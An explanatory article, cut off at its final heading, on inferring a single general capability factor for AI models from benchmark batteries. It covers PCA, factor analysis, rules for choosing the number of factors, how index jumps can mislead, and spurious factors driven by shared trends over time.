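# Measuring general AI capability with one latent factor: where linear models fail when performance jumps

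## What a general capability factor is, and what can jump

A general capability factor is a single number per AI model that researchers infer from the model's scores on many benchmarks and interpret as a measure of its overall ability. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), an interdisciplinary review, defines a benchmark as a set of test data together with a performance metric, which a research community takes to represent some task or ability and uses as a shared basis for comparing models. A benchmark battery is a set of benchmarks whose scores are combined. A capability index is a number that an organisation computes from a battery and publishes for each model.

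The approach comes from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on quite different mental tests were correlated, and proposed that one hidden quantity, g, explained this. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applies the same reasoning to AI, with model releases in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. Economists use nearly the same equation to summarise many economic statistics, and have long studied what happens to such a summary when the economy changes suddenly.

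### A table of scores, and one number for each row

The table below gives scores, in percent, that Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks commercial models, reported in October 2026. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 coding tasks in real software projects, graded on whether a project's maintainer would accept the change. Terminal-Bench-Science has 70 scientific research tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 hard exam questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and the CritPt subset has 40 research-level physics questions. The last column is the company's own capability index, which also draws on five other evaluations.

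| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench-Science | HLE-Diamond | CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Intelligence Index v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 46 | 59 | 68 | 61 | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 42 | 63 | 64 | 72 | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 25.5 | 34 | 37 | 45 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (DeepSeek) | 28 | 13 | – | – | 32 |

Kimi's coding score comes from 杨 (2026), in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*; a dash marks a score that neither text quotes.

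The columns mostly rank the models in the same order. The top two models beat the bottom two wherever the table has scores, so a reader who knows one column can guess a good deal about the others, which is why one number might replace each row. However, Opus 5.5 leads Astra on coding and the exam but trails it on research tasks and physics, and DeepSeek's model scores slightly higher than Kimi on coding but 21 points lower on research tasks. Some of these gaps are small enough to be luck, since a single question on the physics test is worth 2.5 points.

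When two models are close, their ranking depends on how one combines their scores. A plain average of the four benchmarks puts Astra at about 60 and Opus 5.5 at 58.5. The Intelligence Index, which includes more benchmarks, puts Opus 5.5 ahead by a point. Artificial Analysis sets the index's weights in advance, giving 15% each to FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science and 10% each to the other two benchmarks in the table. A factor method instead estimates the corresponding quantities from the scores.

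Several groups rely on these numbers. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) reports that leaderboard rankings inform what organisations buy and what regulators scrutinise. Forecasters use the numbers to follow progress for longer than any one benchmark lasts. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures the speed of progress on a single capability scale, projects it forward, and looks for sudden accelerations. This work underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI publishes. Developers also use such indices; Anthropic, for example, has adapted Epoch's code to a collection of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the notes page *Epoch AI*.

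### The one-factor equation

The simplest factor model describes every cell of the table with one line:

x_ij = λ_j f_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is the score of model i on benchmark j, after the analyst subtracts that benchmark's average over all models and, usually, divides by its standard deviation. Each model has one value of the latent factor f_i, an unobserved variable inferred from what many scores have in common. Each benchmark has one loading λ_j, which is how strongly its score moves with the factor. The residual e_ij is the rest of the score, which comes from luck, quirks of the test, and any skill that only this benchmark requires.

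Suppose a benchmark has a loading of 0.9 and a model has a factor value of 2. The equation predicts a score 1.8 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. If the model scores 1.5 standard deviations above, the residual is −0.3. For 100 models and 12 benchmarks, the 1,200 scores reduce to 100 factor values and 12 loadings, plus residuals, which are small if one factor fits the scores well.

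When all loadings are positive, a model with a higher factor value has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. The predicted scores therefore cannot put Kimi ahead of DeepSeek's model on research tasks and behind it on coding, so at least one residual has to account for the reversal. How much reversal to tolerate before adding a second factor is an empirical question. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes. In one, a single ability explains everything that benchmarks share. In the other, which the paper calls the naive assumption of many leaderboards, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and one score does not help predict the rest.

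The factor has no natural unit. Doubling every f_i and halving every λ_j leaves all predictions unchanged, so we can only describe the size of a jump relative to a reference, such as the distance between two familiar models. For example, Epoch AI scales its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to its *FAQ*.

A good fit does not show that a single thing inside the models causes their scores. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical regularity in test scores, from psychological g, a real capacity that would explain the regularity. Test scores can correlate because the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller skills. In AI, they can also correlate because developers train on much the same internet text, or because later models are better at most things.

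The factor model makes four assumptions. First, the expected score on benchmark j is linear in f, so one more unit of f adds λ_j to it whether the AI model is weak or strong. Second, the loadings are the same for every AI model in the table. Third, the residuals of different benchmarks are unrelated, since the factor is supposed to capture whatever the benchmarks share. Fourth, every f_i refers to the same benchmarks, scored in the same way.

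### The same equation with months for rows

Li, Fan and Liao (2020), in *Recent Developments on Factor Models and its Applications in Econometric Learning*, write the economists' version as y_it = b_i′f_t + u_it, where i indexes economic series, such as employment or industrial output, t indexes time periods, b_i is a loading and u_it is a residual. With one factor, the two equations are identical. Each time period corresponds to a model in the AI table, and each economic series corresponds to a benchmark. Results about economic panels therefore carry over in principle, though the AI table is an awkward panel in several ways.

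AI benchmark panels are small. The statistical guarantees for economic panels depend on a factor that affects many series, and the factor is easier to distinguish from noise as the number of series grows. The Intelligence Index has only nine evaluations, and Zhu's battery has twelve benchmarks.

Months also arrive at equal intervals, whereas the AI table gains a row when a company decides to release a model. Releases cluster in time, and each is meant to improve on earlier ones. Krakauer points out that this inflates the correlations between benchmarks, because early models do badly on all of them and later models do well. It is also not obvious what should count as a row. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a larger gap than the one between the first and third models in the table above. Zhu treats each setting as a separate row,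 while Epoch AI keeps one row per model and uses the best score across settings on each benchmark.

Most cells in a table of models and benchmarks are empty. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which fill about 19% of the grid. Krakauer's smaller table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks is 42% full. Of the 421 model configurations that Zhu retained, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Economic panels also have gaps, which Li and colleagues discuss in part of their survey, but the gaps in AI data follow a pattern because evaluators seldom run old benchmarks on new models or new benchmarks on old models. As a result, the scores needed to directly compare models before and after a jump are the most likely to be missing.

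Part of the reason is saturation, which occurs when scores are so close to a benchmark's maximum that it no longer separates models. Krakauer measures it by the spread of scores among models released at about the same time. As that spread shrinks towards zero, the benchmark's scores have no variation for a factor to explain. Benchmarks saturate fast. Frontier models gained 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, the parent of HLE-Diamond, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Zhu cites a review that found nearly half of sixty benchmarks were saturated, and that older ones were saturated more often.

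Evaluators respond by changing the benchmarks. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, from its index as saturated. The CritPt column in the table above omits 30 questions that seven leading models had solved in all five attempts, so its difficulty depends on which models existed when it was designed. Epoch AI instead keeps old benchmarks in the fit. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59, from WinoGrande, an early test of common-sense reasoning, to benchmarks on which leading models still struggle, and requires at least four scores per model. Old and new models don't need to share a benchmark as long as a chain of models with shared benchmarks connects them.

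Finally, developers know which benchmarks count and can train towards them. The gain from training towards one benchmark belongs in that benchmark's residual, but training towards the whole battery raises the factor, and nobody can tell from the battery's scores whether general ability has really improved. Epoch AI concedes that its index may overestimate some models for this reason. Artificial Analysis tries to limit the problem by using questions or answers that developers cannot see. These carry 60% of the weight in its current index, up from 45% in version 4.3.

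### Five events that can look like a jump

A chart of an index over time can lurch upwards for quite different reasons. The one-factor equation copes perfectly well with some of them.

A level shift is a one-off jump in the factor. For example, a developer might find a training improvement that makes its next model better at everything, after which progress resumes at the old pace. If the gain is one unit of f, a benchmark with a loading of 0.9 rises by 0.9 and a benchmark with a loading of 0.6 rises by 0.6. A pure level shift violates no assumption of the linear model, because the model does not assume smooth progress. The fit does not depend on the order of the rows, so an analyst could shuffle the models and get the same factor value for each.

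A trend break is a lasting change in the factor's rate of growth. Epoch AI reports that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. That month saw the release of the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A trend break is also consistent with the one-factor equation, but it violates the assumption of steady growth that forecasters make when they extend a line. With only a few releases, it is hard to tell a trend break from a level shift. OpenAI's o1-mini scored about 137 on the ECI in September 2024 and its o1 scored about 143 that December, and a single step fits those two points as well as a steeper line does.

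A loading break is a change in how benchmarks relate to the factor. It violates the assumption that loadings are the same for every AI model. In Krakauer's example, from the same months, mathematics and hard science questions seemed to separate from tests that reward broad recall once reasoning models arrived, although the evidence is four models, too few to confirm it. Suppose a new training method greatly improves mathematics and barely affects recall. A factor model with fixed loadings can only fit a moderate rise in f, which is too small for the mathematics benchmarks and too large for the others, and the differences end up in the residuals. Those residuals then move together, which also violates the assumption that they are unrelated.

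A smooth rise in capability can also cross a steep part of a benchmark's response curve, which relates expected score to capability. There, as Epoch AI puts it, "a little extra intelligence goes a long way". All-or-nothing grading can make the curve steep. GDP.pdf, a benchmark in the Intelligence Index, tests work on long professional documents and gives credit for a task only if the answer meets every criterion, with about 13 criteria per task. Suppose a model meets each criterion with the same probability and independently of the others. Raising that probability from 80% to 90% lifts the share of tasks passed from about 6% to 25%, and a further rise to 95% lifts it to 51%. Capability has not jumped in any useful sense, but the assumption of a straight-line relationship between factor and score has failed. The error is largest when several benchmarks in the battery reach their steep parts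 together, because a simultaneous rise in scores appears in a linear model as a rise in the factor.

Changing the battery of benchmarks violates the assumption of fixed columns and moves the index even when no model has changed. When Artificial Analysis replaced three heavily used benchmarks in January 2026, the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, VentureBeat reported. A new battery can also widen the gaps between models, which is much easier to misread than a drop that large. When version 5 of the index replaced version 4.3, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 points to 20. The gap between the leader and the best model with downloadable (or soon to be downloadable) weights also grew, from 3 points to 12, which a reader comparing the two charts could easily mistake for a sudden lead. Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index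 alongside version 5 to follow capability on one continuous scale. Estimating the scale from overlapping scores, as Epoch AI does with the ECI, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The ECI fits all models and benchmarks jointly, so a model's value can shift slightly when someone adds data about other models.

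## Extracting one factor with principal components and factor analysis

To fit the one-factor equation, an analyst uses a table of scores to compute the correlation between each pair of benchmarks, then derives each benchmark's loading from those correlations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the weighted sums of scores with the most variance. Factor analysis instead splits each score into a part shared with other benchmarks and a part specific to that benchmark. Researchers who have applied these methods to AI models have reported between one and eight factors. Much of that disagreement comes from choices about which models to include, how to treat their scores and when to stop adding factors.

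### Preparing the scores

The analyst first decides which models count as separate rows. Public leaderboards contain many near-copies because anyone can slightly retrain a downloadable model, or merge two, and submit the result. *AI Cartography* warns that treating near-copies as independent makes estimates look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the most copied model families. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac used a clustering algorithm and a comparison of model names to reduce a set of 3,862 Hugging Face leaderboard models to 591. Looser filters that kept 1,599 or 2,415 models gave very similar results, so near-copies did not drive their findings.

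The standard versions of both methods need a score for every model on every task. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) ran all 60 of its models on all 44 of its tasks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) dropped 181 of 4,576 models because their results were incomplete. Dropping incomplete models loses few of them on a leaderboard that runs the same tests on every model, but it would have removed more than three quarters of Zhu's model configurations.

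The alternative is to estimate the missing scores. Nearest-neighbour imputation finds the models whose known scores are most similar to those of the model with the gap, and averages their scores on the missing benchmark. This tends to strengthen the correlations already in the table. It also underestimates jumps in performance, because an average can't exceed the highest score among the neighbours. If a new model is far ahead of its predecessors, its imputed scores will be close to theirs, and its factor value will be too low.

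Next, the analyst may convert each score p, written as a fraction, to its logit, ln(p / (1 − p)). A rise from 50% to 60% then becomes a gain of 0.41, and a rise from 90% to 95% becomes a gain of 0.75. This suits benchmarks on which the last few points are the hardest to get. Finally, the analyst standardises each column, so that every benchmark has a variance of one, and computes the correlation between every pair of columns. Without standardising, PCA would give more weight to benchmarks with widely spread scores, whether or not they measure capability better.

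### Principal components

Suppose a battery has ten benchmarks and every pair correlates at 0.7. The correlation matrix R is then a ten-by-ten grid with 1 on the diagonal and 0.7 everywhere else. PCA looks for a set of weights w, with squares that sum to one, that gives the weighted sum of scores the largest possible variance. The solution is an eigenvector of R, which is a set of weights that satisfies

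R w = μ w

μ is the corresponding eigenvalue, and it equals the variance of the weighted sum. In this example, all ten weights are equal, at about 0.32, and the eigenvalue is 1 + 9 × 0.7 = 7.3. Ten standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 10, so the first principal component accounts for 73% of it. The other nine components each have an eigenvalue of 0.3.

In real data the correlations differ from pair to pair, but if n benchmarks have an average correlation of r, the first eigenvalue is still at least 1 + (n − 1)r. So a battery whose benchmarks are all moderately correlated will always have a large first component, whatever the reason for the correlations. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, whose 2024 work Kearns summarises, found that the first component of seven benchmark scores for 77 models accounted for about 80% of total variance.

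### Factor analysis

PCA approximates the whole correlation matrix, including the diagonal, whereas factor analysis leaves part of the diagonal unexplained. Under the one-factor equation, the correlation between benchmarks j and k is λ_j λ_k, because they share only the factor. Benchmark j's variance of 1 splits into the communality λ_j², which it shares with the other benchmarks, and a remainder ψ_j, which consists of noise and skills that only this benchmark tests.

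Maimon and colleagues describe a common way to estimate the loadings, known as principal axis factoring:

1. Guess each benchmark's communality. The simplest guess is 1.
2. Put these guesses on the diagonal of the correlation matrix in place of the ones.
3. Take the largest eigenvalue and its eigenvector, and multiply the eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue. This gives the loadings.
4. Square the loadings to get new communalities, and repeat from step 2 until they stop changing.

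If the first guess for each communality is 1, the first round is PCA. In the ten-benchmark example, it gives communalities of 0.73. The second round gives 0.703, the third gives 0.7003, and the estimates converge to 0.7, a loading of about 0.84 for each benchmark. The factor then accounts for 70% of total variance, compared with 73% for the principal component, because the component includes a little of each benchmark's private variance.

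The gap is wider when there are fewer benchmarks. With three benchmarks that correlate at 0.7, the figure is 80% with PCA and still 70% with factor analysis. With 44 benchmarks the two figures are less than one point apart, so economists with hundreds of series lose little by using PCA. The percentage also depends on whether it is a share of total or common variance. In the example, the same fit has a single factor that accounts for 70% of total variance and 100% of common variance.

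Evidence from AI data mildly favours factor analysis. Maimon and colleagues applied both methods to their 60 models and found that several principal components each depended on a single task. They then averaged each model's scores across factors and compared the averages with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. For the 13 models that were also on the site, the correlation was 0.73 with factor analysis and 0.28 with PCA. But a plain average of the task scores correlated more strongly than either, at about 0.86.

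Kearns ran a test closer to forecasting a jump. He hid one of 19 reasoning tasks and estimated each model's capabilities from the other 18. He then fitted the relation between those capabilities and the hidden task on the weakest 80% of models, and used it to predict the scores of the strongest 20%. He repeated this for each task. The average squared error was 1.16 with a factor model that also included model size, and 1.47 with PCA. The difference was not statistically significant, and the added size variable could account for some of it.

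### A score for each model

With PCA, a model's score is the weighted sum of its standardised benchmark scores. Factor analysis has to estimate f_i while allowing for noise. The regression method, which Maimon and colleagues use, gives this estimate when there is one factor:

f̂_i = (Σ_j λ_j x_ij / ψ_j) / (1 + Σ_j λ_j² / ψ_j)

Factor analysis weights each benchmark in proportion to λ_j / ψ_j, its loading divided by its private variance, so a benchmark with a high loading and little private variance counts much more than the rest. If five benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and five have loadings of 0.6, factor analysis gives each benchmark in the first group five times the weight of each in the second, while PCA gives it only about 1.4 times the weight.

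The two methods therefore respond differently when a model improves sharply on a single benchmark. In this battery, a gain of one standard deviation on one high-loading benchmark raises the factor score by 0.19, and the same gain on one low-loading benchmark raises it by 0.04. These gains raise the principal component score, scaled to a variance of one, by 0.15 and 0.11 respectively. Factor analysis gives little weight to an isolated gain on a benchmark that has correlated weakly with the others. This is helpful if the gain comes from training for that benchmark, but harmful if the benchmark is the first to detect a new ability.

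The 1 in the denominator also pulls every estimate slightly towards the average. With all ten scores, the method recovers about 96% of a true difference between models, on average. With fewer scores it recovers less, so a new model tested on only a few benchmarks can look closer to average than it is.

### How many factors to keep

A battery of ten benchmarks has ten principal components, and most of them are noise. The Kaiser rule, the most widely used rule for discarding them, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above one. Wilson and Cooper (2008) give the rationale in *Finding the magic number*: a factor should account for at least as much variance as a single variable. They also cite a review that found more than 1,700 psychology studies using exploratory factor analysis over two years, most of which relied on this rule.

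The Kaiser rule doesn't account for chance correlations. Uncorrelated variables have eigenvalues of exactly one in an infinite sample, but in a finite sample some pairs correlate by chance, so the largest eigenvalue always exceeds one, according to a page from the University of Denver. The effect is large when a table has nearly as many columns as rows. For 60 models and 44 benchmarks with random scores, random-matrix theory predicts a largest eigenvalue of about 3.2 and around 18 eigenvalues above one. The psychologist William Revelle called the Kaiser rule the worst available (quoted in McArdle, 2016).

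That alternative is parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real table, and computes their eigenvalues. The analyst then compares the first real eigenvalue with the typical first random one, the second with the typical second, and so on, keeping each factor until a real eigenvalue is no larger than its random counterpart. For 156 models and ten benchmarks, the first random eigenvalue is about 1.45, so the threshold for the first factor is much lower than in the wider table.

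Simulation studies generally rate parallel analysis as one of the more accurate rules for choosing the number of factors, but a dominant first factor makes it too strict about later ones. The eigenvalues must add up to the number of benchmarks. With ten benchmarks and a first eigenvalue of 7.3, the other nine add up to only 2.7, but the analyst compares them with eigenvalues from random data that add up to nearly nine. A real but modest second factor can easily fail this test.

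Economists often use criteria that Jushan Bai and Serena Ng published in 2002. Bai and Ng (2002) fit PCA with k factors, measure the average squared residual V(k), and add a penalty for each factor. One version chooses the k that minimises

ln V(k) + k × ((N + T) / NT) × ln(NT / (N + T))

where N is the number of series and T the number of time periods, or here the number of benchmarks and models. With ten benchmarks and 156 models the penalty is 0.24, so another factor has to cut the remaining variance by at least 21% to be worth keeping. With 44 benchmarks and 60 models it has to cut it by 12%. Adding more models hardly helps when there are few benchmarks: with 1,560 models and ten benchmarks, the threshold is still almost 21%. Bai and Ng proved that their criteria find the true number of factors as both dimensions grow large, which is little comfort to anyone with a battery of ten.

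### Why studies find one, three or eight factors

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind, using models released between 2020 and January 2023. It chose the number of factors with the Hull method, which balances that number against goodness of fit. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed a much larger set of models, with data from Artificial Analysis. The table compares these two studies with the four already introduced.

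| Study | Models | Battery | How they chose the structure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Hull method | Three correlated factors, together 82% of total variance |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | Parallel analysis, then model fit | One general factor (66% of total variance) and one narrower factor |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 tasks | Kaiser rule and an 85% variance threshold | Eight uncorrelated factors |
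| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 reasoning tasks | Parallel analysis | Five factors, the largest with 72% of common variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | Parallel analysis | One factor, 75% of total variance |
| *AI Cartography* | Over 4,000 | Questions from 6 benchmarks | Comparison of six structures | One general factor and six benchmark-specific factors |

These results conflict less than the counts suggest. Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models "are not monolithic", but their 27 tasks had an average correlation of 0.56. Their first principal component therefore accounts for at least 58% of total variance, by the lower limit given earlier. The same calculation gives at least 75% for Ilić and Gignac, whose tests had an average correlation of 0.73. Both datasets have a dominant common dimension, and the studies differ in how they describe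 the remaining variance.

Part of the difference comes from rotation. With two or more factors, many different sets of loadings reproduce the correlations equally well, and the analyst picks the one that is easiest to interpret. If half the benchmarks in a battery test mathematics and half test recall, one solution might have a general factor on which every benchmark loads at 0.8, and a contrast factor on which the mathematics benchmarks load at 0.4 and the recall benchmarks at −0.4. Rotating both by 45 degrees produces a mathematics factor, on which the mathematics benchmarks load at 0.85 and the recall benchmarks at 0.28, and a recall factor with those loadings swapped. The fit is identical, but the largest factor's share of common variance falls from 80% to 50%, and the solution no longer shows a general factor.

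Maimon and colleagues used varimax, a rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated and makes each one load heavily on a few tasks, so they unsurprisingly found eight distinct skills rather than a general one. Rotation may also explain part of a drop that Kearns found. When he replaced raw scores with logits, the largest factor's share of common variance fell from 72% to 41%, and a second factor accounted for 37%. The transformation clearly matters, but the software may also have produced a different rotation.

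Retention rules account for more of the disagreement. In the ten-benchmark example, an 85% threshold would keep five components even though only one factor exists, because the first component reaches only 73% and each of the others adds three points of noise. Maimon and colleagues combined such a threshold with the Kaiser rule. With their 60 models and 44 tasks, parallel analysis would have required the eighth eigenvalue to exceed roughly 1.9 instead of 1. They showed that the eight factors barely changed when they removed single tasks or 30% of the models, but this stability doesn't establish whether a factor is a skill or the profile of a few unusual models. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 5.2 standard deviations above the mean on their factor for truthfulness and following instructions. In a sample of 60, one score that extreme makes up nearly half of the factor's variance, so a jump by a single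 outlying model can produce a new factor.

At the other extreme, parallel analysis supported keeping one factor in Ilić and Gignac's data, but the one-factor model fitted poorly. So did the model they had expected to fit, which had four narrower factors based on theories of human intelligence. A model with a general factor and a weaker one for knowledge and reading fitted after they allowed three pairs of tests to share extra variance. They made some of these changes after seeing where the model misfitted, so the details need confirmation on other data. Kearns had over four thousand AI models, and a sample that large pushes the eigenvalues from random data close to one, which lets parallel analysis keep smaller factors.

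The choice of benchmarks matters at least as much. Burnell and colleagues included tests of next-word prediction, which formed a separate factor. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, correlated at 0.44 with their reasoning factor and at −0.50 with the next-word factor. They could not have found this split without those tests. With 27 tasks and 29 models, their three-factor model also fitted poorly by conventional standards, although a Bayesian analysis produced similar groups.

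Haznitrama and colleagues selected ten standard benchmarks of intelligence and practical ability, all of which load above 0.76 on the single factor. Some of that agreement may reflect the models' release dates. A different set of benchmarks might agree less. The paper's image version of Raven's matrices, a classic puzzle test, correlated at only 0.09 with the average of standard benchmarks, though this result comes from a handful of models.

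*AI Cartography* compares structures most directly, fitting six of them to the same answers and checking their predictions on held-out data. A single general factor predicted held-out answers quite well, with an AUC of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A bifactor model reached 0.95. This model gives every question a loading on the general factor and another on a factor for its own benchmark, with all factors uncorrelated. Letting the benchmark factors correlate improved the fit to the original data but cut the AUC to 0.77, a sign of overfitting. Some pairs of questions were still more closely related than the bifactor model could explain.

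These structural choices affect rankings mainly at the top. *AI Cartography* ranked the models by the general factor, adjusting for size, training type and contributor, and this ranking correlated with the leaderboard's at 0.86. But only one model from the leaderboard's top 1% stayed in the top 1%, so the overall agreement is not very reassuring for anyone looking for jumps at the frontier.

### General capability and "Claudiness"

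In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI, which then combined 39 benchmarks. He kept benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, with one row per model as in the ECI. He converted the scores to logits, filled in each missing score with a distance-weighted average from the five nearest models, and extracted the components.

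The first component accounted for about half of the total variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even. GPQA Diamond had the largest at 0.30, followed by a coding benchmark at 0.29 and a set of competition mathematics problems at 0.28. FrontierMath Tier 4, which contains research-level mathematics, had a weight of 0.19. Burnham interprets this component as general capability.

The second component was borderline in a parallel analysis, and the rest looked like noise. It had large positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on two visual benchmarks and FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham first read it as being good at acting as an agent but bad at vision and perhaps at mathematics. A colleague said, "it's Claude". The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models from Anthropic, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.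 GPT-5 and the much weaker GPT-4o-mini both scored near the bottom, which is possible because the second component is uncorrelated with the first and so reflects a model's relative strengths rather than its overall level of ability.

The statistical evidence for this component is probably weaker than "borderline" suggests. A Claude model's nearest neighbours are likely to include other Claude models, so imputation would copy scores within the family and make its members look more alike. Random tables without imputed cells lack this added similarity, so they are too easy a test. The pattern does match what Anthropic was known to prioritise, though, and Burnham's colleague recognised it from the weights before seeing a list of models.

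### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham offers two explanations for the dominant first component. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated. Developers can improve a model only by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Benchmark scores still rise together, because customers want models that do many things and developers pay to improve all the abilities.

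Past scores look much the same in both worlds, so PCA can't distinguish them. The worlds differ in what should happen when a developer makes a breakthrough in one domain, such as mathematics. In the deep world, the mathematics scores rise because the underlying ability has improved, so the same model should also get better at coding, science and office work without targeted effort. In the contingent world, the mathematics scores jump but the others don't improve until someone invests in them.

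Burnham's weights show how much the first component would rise in each case. If the scores are standardised and the weights stay fixed, a new model that gains two standard deviations on all twelve of the most heavily weighted benchmarks raises the component by 6.1. If it gains two standard deviations on only the three mathematics benchmarks among them, the component rises by 1.4, the same as for a gain of about half a standard deviation on all twelve. A reader who sees only the component would conclude that general capability had made a modest jump, and would have to look at the individual benchmarks to discover that nine of the twelve scores had not moved.

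Burnham sees the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and agentic tasks, and the Claude models in his data, released in 2024 and 2025, were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He finds stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data for particular industries, though they might spend this money even if such training generalises well. There are past examples of both worlds. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, whereas early language models, trained only to predict text, overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once.

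*AI Cartography* provides some further evidence for both explanations. In its sample of downloadable models, a tenfold increase in model size goes with a rise of about one unit in the general factor, and this relationship is very stable across contributors, so scaling up a model looks like a deep improvement. Instruction tuning looks contingent, because it goes with a rise of 1.8 units on the factor specific to IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, and a fall of 0.2 on the general factor. Each explanation may be right about a different kind of progress, in which case the effects of a breakthrough would depend on how the developer achieved it.

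A cleaner test would use a benchmark that measures something unusual and that developers have not trained towards. If models' scores on it still followed the general component, that would support the deep explanation. Burnham notes that this test is hard to arrange, because outsiders don't know what a model was trained on and so can't tell what is unusual for it. Benchmarks that top models fail also tend to attract attention, which biases the set available for the test. The answer affects forecasts of how broadly AI will improve, because if the contingent explanation is right, capabilities can keep rising together only while developers can afford to work on each of them.

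## How much of the factor is a shared trend over time

Benchmark scores can share a large first component simply because newer models do better than older ones. Suppose release date accounts for a share s of the variance in each of two benchmarks, and the benchmarks correlate at c among models released at the same time. Across the whole table, their correlation is

r = s + (1 − s) c

If release date accounts for 60% of the variance in each benchmark's scores and the benchmarks share nothing else, they still correlate at 0.6. With ten such benchmarks, the first principal component would account for 64% of the total variance, and factor analysis would give a single factor, release date, that accounts for all of the common variance. Real benchmarks depend on date about this strongly. Krakauer found that a straight-line trend over time accounted for between 47% of the variance (on GSM8K, a set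 of school mathematics problems) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond).

The correlation between two benchmarks also depends on how long a period the models cover. If two benchmarks correlate at 0.6 among models released at about the same time, they correlate at 0.8 when release date accounts for half the variance in each one's scores, and at 0.96 when it accounts for 90%. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own figures. Across 15 benchmarks, it found a median rank correlation, which compares only the order of the models, of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI treats this small gap as support for a single capability scale.

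METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would put models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking could more easily differ from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI thinks the wide range of dates helps explain why METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath correlate so highly with other benchmarks, even though current models differ on them. Some pairs of benchmarks may share as few as five models, and with five models even a rank correlation of 0.9 is not statistically significant in a conventional two-sided test.

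Two capability indices may also agree partly because both rise with release date. In *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), also by Zhu, estimated capability has a rank correlation of 0.88 with release date across 757 models, and of 0.93 with the ECI across 504. If the ECI correlates equally strongly with release date, that shared trend alone would produce a correlation of about 0.77 between the two indices.

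### Factors in data that have none

Series can produce a large factor even if they don't share a trend. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous value plus a random step. Onatski and Wang (2021), in *Spurious Factor Analysis*, showed that when an economist applies PCA to many unrelated random walks, a few components absorb nearly all the variation. As the numbers of series and time periods grow, the k-th component's share of total variance approaches

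6 / (kπ)²

In data with no common cause, the first component accounts for 61% of the variance, the second for 15% and the third for 7%, for a total of 83%.

The formula comes from how a random walk's values are correlated over time. After each series' mean is subtracted, PCA can start from a grid with one row and one column for each time period. Each cell holds the product of a series' values in those two periods, averaged over all series. For random walks, this grid approaches a known function with eigenvalues 1/π², 1/(2π)², 1/(3π)² and so on. These add up to 1/6, and dividing each by that total gives the shares above. The matching components are cosine waves, and the first is a half wave that runs from one extreme at the start of the sample to the other at the end. A random walk usually spends the early part of the sample on one side of its average and the later part on the other, so this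 curve fits most series fairly well, with a positive loading for some and a negative loading for others.

The usual checks don't detect the problem. Standard information criteria also favour a few factors. Economists might then run a Dickey–Fuller test on the residuals to check whether they behave like a random walk. The test often rejects that hypothesis, which makes it look as if the factors had explained the random-walk behaviour in the data.

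*Spurious Factors in Data with Local-to-Unit Roots* (Onatski and Wang, 2024) describes a test that Harald Uhlig ran in 2009 while commenting on a study that had extracted factors from 245 quarterly economic series. He generated unrelated series that were about as persistent as the real ones and extracted factors from them. These factors explained such a similar share of the variance that he first suspected an error in his code.

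Onatski and Wang advise researchers to always compare an analysis of levels with one of differences, which replaces each value with its change since the previous period. Differencing turns unrelated random walks into unrelated random steps, so the spurious factors disappear. Changes in a genuine common factor should still show up in many series at once.

### How far the result applies to AI models

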